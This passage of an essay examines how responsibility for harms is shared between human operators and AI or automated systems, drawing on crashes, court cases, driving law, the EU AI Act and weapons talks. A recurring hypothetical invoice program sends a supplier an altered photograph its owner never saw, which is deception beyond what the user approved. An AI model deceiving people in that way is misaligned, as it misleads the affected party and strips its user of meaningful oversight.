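Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. It indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could notice the fault only through patients' complaints of pain, and because investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer before they became public. Operators therefore seem most likely to be blamed when an interface gives them just enough information and power to appear in control.

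The driver of an Uber test car was in this position in 2018, when the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against her. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software was driving.

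Operators can be blamed for more than they controlled, for several reasons. Reporters describe an accident before anyone has studied the software. The operator was present and did something visible, while the designers made their choices years earlier. Rules can also leave only the operator to blame. According to Elish, regulators consider an autopilot to be working as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even if the handover then goes wrong. Public opinion probably adds to the blame, since Carro and Lagnado found that people rated a human as more responsible than an AI system for the same act.

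### Accepting a job that nobody could do

A critic of Elish could reply that the operator should have refused the job. A lifeguard who can't swim is to blame for becoming a lifeguard, even if he couldn't save the person who drowned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a pilot has a similar duty to check, or have others check, whether his aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later can't prevent a collision, he may be responsible for it.

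In tracing, we look for responsibility in an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a reviewer who signs off on 1,000 actions an hour, knowing that she can check only 60, deserves blame for signing off, whether or not she could have stopped any particular action.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas has pressed the main objection to tracing, which is that people often can't foresee where an earlier choice will lead. A reviewer in her first week may not know how quickly her attention will fade, though a company that has employed hundreds of reviewers probably does. The reviewer may also have had little choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the philosophers' story in which a captain orders Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot and says all of them will be shot if he refuses. Responsibility for the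 death traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. Similarly, an employer who tells a worker to take on an impossible supervisory task or lose her job is responsible for the choice she faces.

Tracing also shifts blame to the earlier decision to accept the job. If two reviewers accept the same hopeless job with the same knowledge, they are equally to blame for accepting it, even if only one of their agents causes harm. Tracing therefore justifies blaming many supervisors to some degree, but seldom for the whole accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check a system in advance.

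### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began in the debate over autonomous weapons as a demand that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Being in the loop does not by itself meet this demand, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is also in the loop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on that of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while a stranger outside needs help is not responding to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but not through a process that is his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to machines by treating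 them as part of the process through which people decide, and they cite Clark and Chalmers in support.

Their **tracking** condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Good results alone don't show that a system meets this condition. They describe a program that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

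The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justly hold her accountable for those effects.

A narrow channel can satisfy the tracking condition if the machine already has the right reasons built in. If the maker ensures that the program never sends an altered image, the program complies with the owner's objection to deceit even though she has sent it no information about that objection. A narrow channel causes difficulties when her reasons change or are hard to express. If she hears that a supplier's husband has died, she can refuse to send the supplier a payment reminder, but she can't ask for a gentler one. The program that altered the photograph failed the condition because it would have altered it however strongly she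 objected to deception.

A person can meet the tracing condition without any bandwidth at the moment of action, because training and testing can give her the understanding beforehand. An owner whose approvals never change anything has no share of the outcome by Douer and Meyer's measure, but she may still have meaningful control over a program that she understands and that acts on her reasons. However, the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though nobody intended misuse.

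In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) requires a human in the loop to understand the AI system's proposals, know enough about how it works, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have time to do so. If nobody can understand why the system reached a conclusion, the human can at best explain why people used the system, but can't justify the result. Few people who review an agent's work with an approval button would meet these requirements.

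The strongest objection to tracking and tracing is that a system can meet both conditions without giving its user any control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the relevant reasons may belong to designers or legislators, and that the person who understands the system need not be its operator. An invoice program that followed its maker's policy and ignored the owner's wishes could therefore be under meaningful human control. Somebody would then be responsible, but it would be unfair to conclude that it was the owner. The account is therefore more useful to designers trying to prevent responsibility gaps than to a victim trying to work out whom to blame.

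### Responsibility shared among many

The problem of many hands arises when several people each contribute a little to a harm. In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) finds this problem in the Uber crash. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had set it not to brake in an emergency unless the driver intervened. Parks concludes that no one was in a position to recognise the pedestrian's need and respond competently. This seems too generous to the driver, who could have looked up, although her inattention would not have killed anyone if the car had braked.

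Luciano Floridi has proposed that every agent in the network that produced such an outcome should be held responsible by default, whatever each intended, though the default can be overridden in particular cases. This gives everyone a reason to prevent harm, including people whose individual actions are harmless by themselves. However, it works more like liability than blame, because it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Anna Strasser has considered whether the machine might also carry part of the moral responsibility, while accepting that people and machines differ in important ways. It would be hard to hold the invoice program to any share assigned to it, since it has no money to pay compensation and probably no conscience, and its maker might use that share as an excuse.

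Parks asks instead that every action affecting people's lives be "answerable to a flesh-and-blood agent or institution". Being answerable means having to give reasons, apologise and make amends, which a person can owe without being to blame. The owner in the refund case may owe her supplier an explanation, an apology and the €500, even if she could not have known about the photograph. A company could abuse this requirement by appointing an employee to apologise for a system she can't influence, which would create another crumple zone. Parks also proposes keeping logs from which regulators and victims can reconstruct a decision, which would make such abuse harder.

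Other accounts focus on what to decide before anything goes wrong. *Behind the Paper*, which introduces a journal article on "co-agency" between humans and AI, lists four things for institutions to settle: how much initiative the system has, which decisions it may make, how people oversee it, and who is responsible. For the refund program, this would have meant deciding in advance whether it could send suppliers evidence that the owner had not seen. Lyreskog and colleagues also put future duties ahead of blame for the past, because they aim to improve the system. Buddeberg argues that everyone affected by AI shares a responsibility to examine the rules for its use, but she regards this shared responsibility as a basis for individual responsibility, not a replacement for it.

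The usual objection to spreading responsibility widely is that nobody has enough of it to act. If the owner, the programmers, the firm that provided the training data and the regulator are all a little responsible for the photograph, each can wait for the others to fix the program. The supplier also wants to know who wronged him, and plans for the future don't fully answer that question. Sharing responsibility therefore works best when each party also has a definite task, such as listing attachments or reading the list.

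### Blaming the pair itself

The remaining possibility is that the pair, or a larger group that includes it, bears responsibility beyond that of its members. Storrs-Fox argues for holding groups responsible using Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many people made mistakes, but each person's guilt may have been small compared with the harm. He thinks that only the group, the British state, was fully culpable. People can blame such a group by demanding an apology from its representative, making it pay compensation or fines, or resenting it. Its members are still responsible for their own parts. Storrs-Fox believes that mixed groups of people and AI agents could fill some responsibility gaps in the same way, and that we should often require AI agents to act only as members of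 such groups.

It is hard to say what blaming the pair itself would add. The owner would have to make any apology and pay any fine. Retraining the program would be a kind of reform, but engineers could do that without blaming anyone. A state has budgets, offices and procedures that survive the departure of any official, so people can demand that the state itself change. But almost everything the pair has belongs to either the owner or the program's maker.

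The pair also fails the usual conditions for collective responsibility. Lyreskog and colleagues describe these as requiring all members to see themselves as part of the group, intend the outcome as that group, and contribute to it. The program contributed to the deception, but the owner didn't intend it, and the program probably doesn't see itself as part of a group. Lyreskog and colleagues think such failures show that the conditions are a poor fit for human-AI systems. Storrs-Fox proposes a less demanding condition, that the group could apply its moral grasp to the action. The pair fails this too, because the interface never showed the owner the photograph. If it had and she had still said yes, the pair might have been culpable, but we could then have blamed her directly.

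Blaming the pair could even make matters worse, because the pair doesn't include the program's maker. The maker trained the program, decided what the owner's screen would show, and is often the only party that can stop the program from deceiving the next supplier.

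## How does the law divide responsibility between user and maker?

A court can't fine a human-AI pair or order it to pay damages, because the pair is not a legal person. Legislators and judges must therefore decide which of the AI system's acts count as the user's and which the maker is responsible for. Their rules depend on assumptions, often unstated, about how much the user could see, how quickly she could respond and what she could change. These assumptions are easiest to find in driving law, which expresses some of them in seconds.

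### Cars that drive themselves

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that needs a human on the loop doesn't qualify. When an authorised car is travelling autonomously, the Act calls a person who could take control but isn't doing so the "user-in-charge".

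The second part of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives this person immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, including dangerous driving. The immunity doesn't cover his own condition or qualifications, so a court can still convict him of being drunk or having no licence. For other purposes he counts as the driver, but under the Act this doesn't mean he is treated as having done what the car did, unless he in fact brought it about.

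The division can shift within seconds, as when a car issues a "transition demand", a signal that the user must take control by the end of a set period.

| Stage | Is the user immune for how the car drives? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving and has made no demand | Yes |
| The car has made a demand and the period is running | Yes |
| The period has ended and he has not taken over | No, unless the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with his inaction |
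| He has taken over, but something the car did earlier leads to an offence | Yes, unless his own careless driving also contributes |

The government has to set requirements so that every legal user, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand to take control and has enough time to prepare and do so. The car must also drive safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

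The Act does not set a time limit in seconds, but UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, does. If the driver ignores a demand to take over, the car must stop itself, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to do so, except in a severe failure. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. Built-in screens that the driver is using for anything other than driving must switch off as soon as the demand begins. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars approved under this regulation for British roads should count as self-driving, although officials decide case by case.

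Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments but less than the slowest drivers needed. The regulation therefore requires the maker to plan for cases where the signal fails. Neither set of rules does much about users losing their driving skill. A user who has hardly driven for a year will probably drive worse when the car hands over control, just as Bainbridge's plant operators performed worse when they had to take over, but the law still holds him to the standard of a careful and competent driver.

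While the user is immune, there may be nobody to convict of the driving offence. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its maker or software developer, with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. The government can suspend the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction. For compensation, a 2018 British law requires the insurer to pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. So an injured pedestrian can treat the user and the car almost as one party and leave others to divide the cost.

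The user-in-charge sections of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* did not take effect when the Act passed. In 2025 the government said it was aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027, so the scheme is largely untested.

### Drivers who have to supervise

Most driver-assistance systems on the road today need constant supervision. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance, the driver remains responsible because such systems don't completely take over the driving. In effect, the driver answers for both himself and the system, on the assumption that he will notice its mistakes in time.

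Prosecutors took a similar approach to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. The criminal court couldn't assign any of the guilt to Uber because the company was never charged. Uber settled with the victim's family, so no civil jury divided the fault either.

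In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

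In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owed about three quarters of the $329 million total despite bearing a third of the fault.

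Much of the dispute was about the interface. According to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), the plaintiffs alleged that the car was defective because it let McGee use Autopilot on that road, checked his attention only through his hands on the wheel, and braked automatically only for objects in its lane. Tesla replied that McGee had overridden the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

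By Tesla's own account, McGee held the wheel with one hand while he searched with the other. A sensor that registers only a hand can't distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is looking at the floor, which supports the plaintiffs' complaint about the design. But by pressing the accelerator, McGee clearly told the car to keep going, and nobody can be sure that a better monitor would have made him lift his foot. Tesla also argued that such verdicts discourage makers from adding safety features that help many drivers and embolden a few. That argument is weaker if the maker encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. The plaintiffs argued on appeal that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

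The jury's percentages depend partly on how badly each party behaved, so they do not measure causal responsibility. If McGee had looked up, the crash would not have happened. If a camera that tracked his eyes would also have prevented it, both he and the design were decisive, and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. Jurors have to make their figures add up to 100, so they cannot rely on causation alone.

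In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the fatal-crash verdict against Tesla. Tesla was still asking a federal appeals court to vacate it in November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### Duties to oversee

Other laws try to prevent harm by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires makers to enable overseers to remain aware of it.

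The AI Act divides both work and responsibility between the maker of a system and the organisation that uses it. The maker must provide an adequate interface, and the organisation must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which helps only if the two make different errors.

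The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

In 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Applying such a rule means deciding how much a person has to do before a decision is no longer the machine's alone. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA only supplied a score, and lenders decided whom to give loans. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lenders relied on it heavily. The law may therefore treat the pair's decision as the machine's when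 the human adds almost nothing. Under that reasoning, a manager who approves every dismissal a program proposes would have a weak case that the decisions were not the program's alone.

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight. He objected that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. He also argued that such policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto the overseers. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that doing so is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and let the public review this evidence.

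One reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in 2023 that a human overseer may also give reasons, treat the person affected with dignity, or slow the process down. A worker about to lose her job may reasonably want to argue with someone, even if that person is no more accurate than the program. But this justifies having an overseer only if the worker can reach the overseer and the overseer can change the decision.

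Others accept Green's evidence and try to specify when oversight can work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A manager with a week to consider a dismissal and her own knowledge of the employee could meet these conditions, but someone who approves an agent's actions every few seconds could not. More time doesn't guarantee effective oversight, though, since many of the systems Green discussed advise on decisions that officials don't have to make in seconds. His demand for evidence in advance is therefore compatible with Article 14, and would make it harder to comply by hiring someone who simply approves whatever the system produces.

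None of these duties ensures that a victim receives compensation. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The software's maker will owe compensation for injuries and certain other losses that a defect causes, even if nobody was negligent. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the supplier who refunded €500 because of an altered photograph.

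### Weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, so a person need not approve each attack. The human judgement may lie in deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

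Because such a decision depends on what people know beforehand, the directive calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and feedback on the weapon's status. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The original 2012 version also said that if an unmanned weapon relied on its operator to choose targets, it was not to choose new ones by itself when the link failed. Those who authorise or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and obey the law of war, so the machine is legally a means by which they act. The word "appropriate" lets the department adapt the standard to each weapon, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show a breach.

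The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the chair of the talks told Reuters in March 2026 that some participants wanted new rules because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Russia and the United States, among others, replied that existing law was enough. The draft at that time said that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed this statement in *Box V* (2026).

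In September 2026, the expert group adopted a non-binding text by consensus. The chair told a preparatory meeting of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. A commander can't judge what a weapon will do unless it is at least predictable and reliable. The text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which partly makes up for the dropped references.

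States already interpret the agreed wording differently. Türkiye told the UN meeting that "control and human judgment" should not be read as requiring constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control.

When the convention's members met again in November, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. At the end of 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so general law determines how responsibility is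 divided among commanders, operators and makers.

### The corporation as a model

The corporation is the nearest thing in law to a composite party. It can own property, sue and pay fines, but it acts only through others, so courts need rules for when someone's act or state of mind counts as the company's.

Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, American federal courts have held a company guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English judges traditionally looked only at people senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". In 1971, the House of Lords held that a Tesco supermarket manager who had failed to notice that his shop was overcharging for washing powder was too junior to count. Since 2023, English law has also treated an economic crime by a senior manager acting within his authority as the company's.

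Under both rules, a prosecutor normally has to find one person with the guilty state of mind. The collective knowledge doctrine relaxes this requirement. In the 1980s, American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court approved this instruction in 1987, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape a duty because no single employee knew enough to see that it applied.

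Courts have been more reluctant to add up intentions. In the bank's case, the jury also had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully, and the appeals court thought this could be inferred from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. In 2010, another appeals court rejected an instruction that would have let jurors find that a contractor had guilty knowledge by combining facts that different employees held innocently. Without such a limit, a company could be guilty of fraud even if nobody in it had meant to deceive anyone. The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues instead that a company's intentions lie in the systems it adopts and keeps using. On her view, a shop that keeps its billing system after learning that it regularly overcharges intends to overcharge.

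Courts have begun to apply these rules to machines. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2020, Singapore's highest court considered a trading program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. The case depended partly on whether the seller knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The majority held that because the program followed fixed rules, what mattered was whether its programmer had known, and he had not. This approach works less well for a program that learns, because its makers may have no particular belief about what it will do.

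Suppose the owner of the invoice program runs her firm as a company. If a court treated the program like a bank employee and added its information about the altered photograph to the owner's knowledge, the company would have known it was making a false claim. If the court looked only at human minds, as in Singapore, nobody would have known. On Bant's approach, the first altered photograph would be little evidence of intent, but the company would intend the later ones if the owner found out about the first and left the program unchanged.

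To treat the pair itself in this way, legislators would have to make it a legal person, with a register showing which person and which program belonged to it and when. It would also need money or insurance, and someone to represent it in court. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, but more than 150 experts objected in an open letter and the Commission didn't pursue the idea. One objection is that such a legal person could shield the people behind it from liability. If the pair owed the supplier €500 and had no money, its owner and the maker might not have to pay the debt.

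Courts would then need a rule for information that never crossed the interface. The reasoning in the bank's case supports treating it as known to the pair, since otherwise a maker could keep the pair ignorant by leaving information off the screen. But a bank can tell its employees to talk to one another, while only the maker can change what the program shows its owner. If the pair were liable for what it "knew", the owner would bear most of the cost unless the law let her recover it from the maker.
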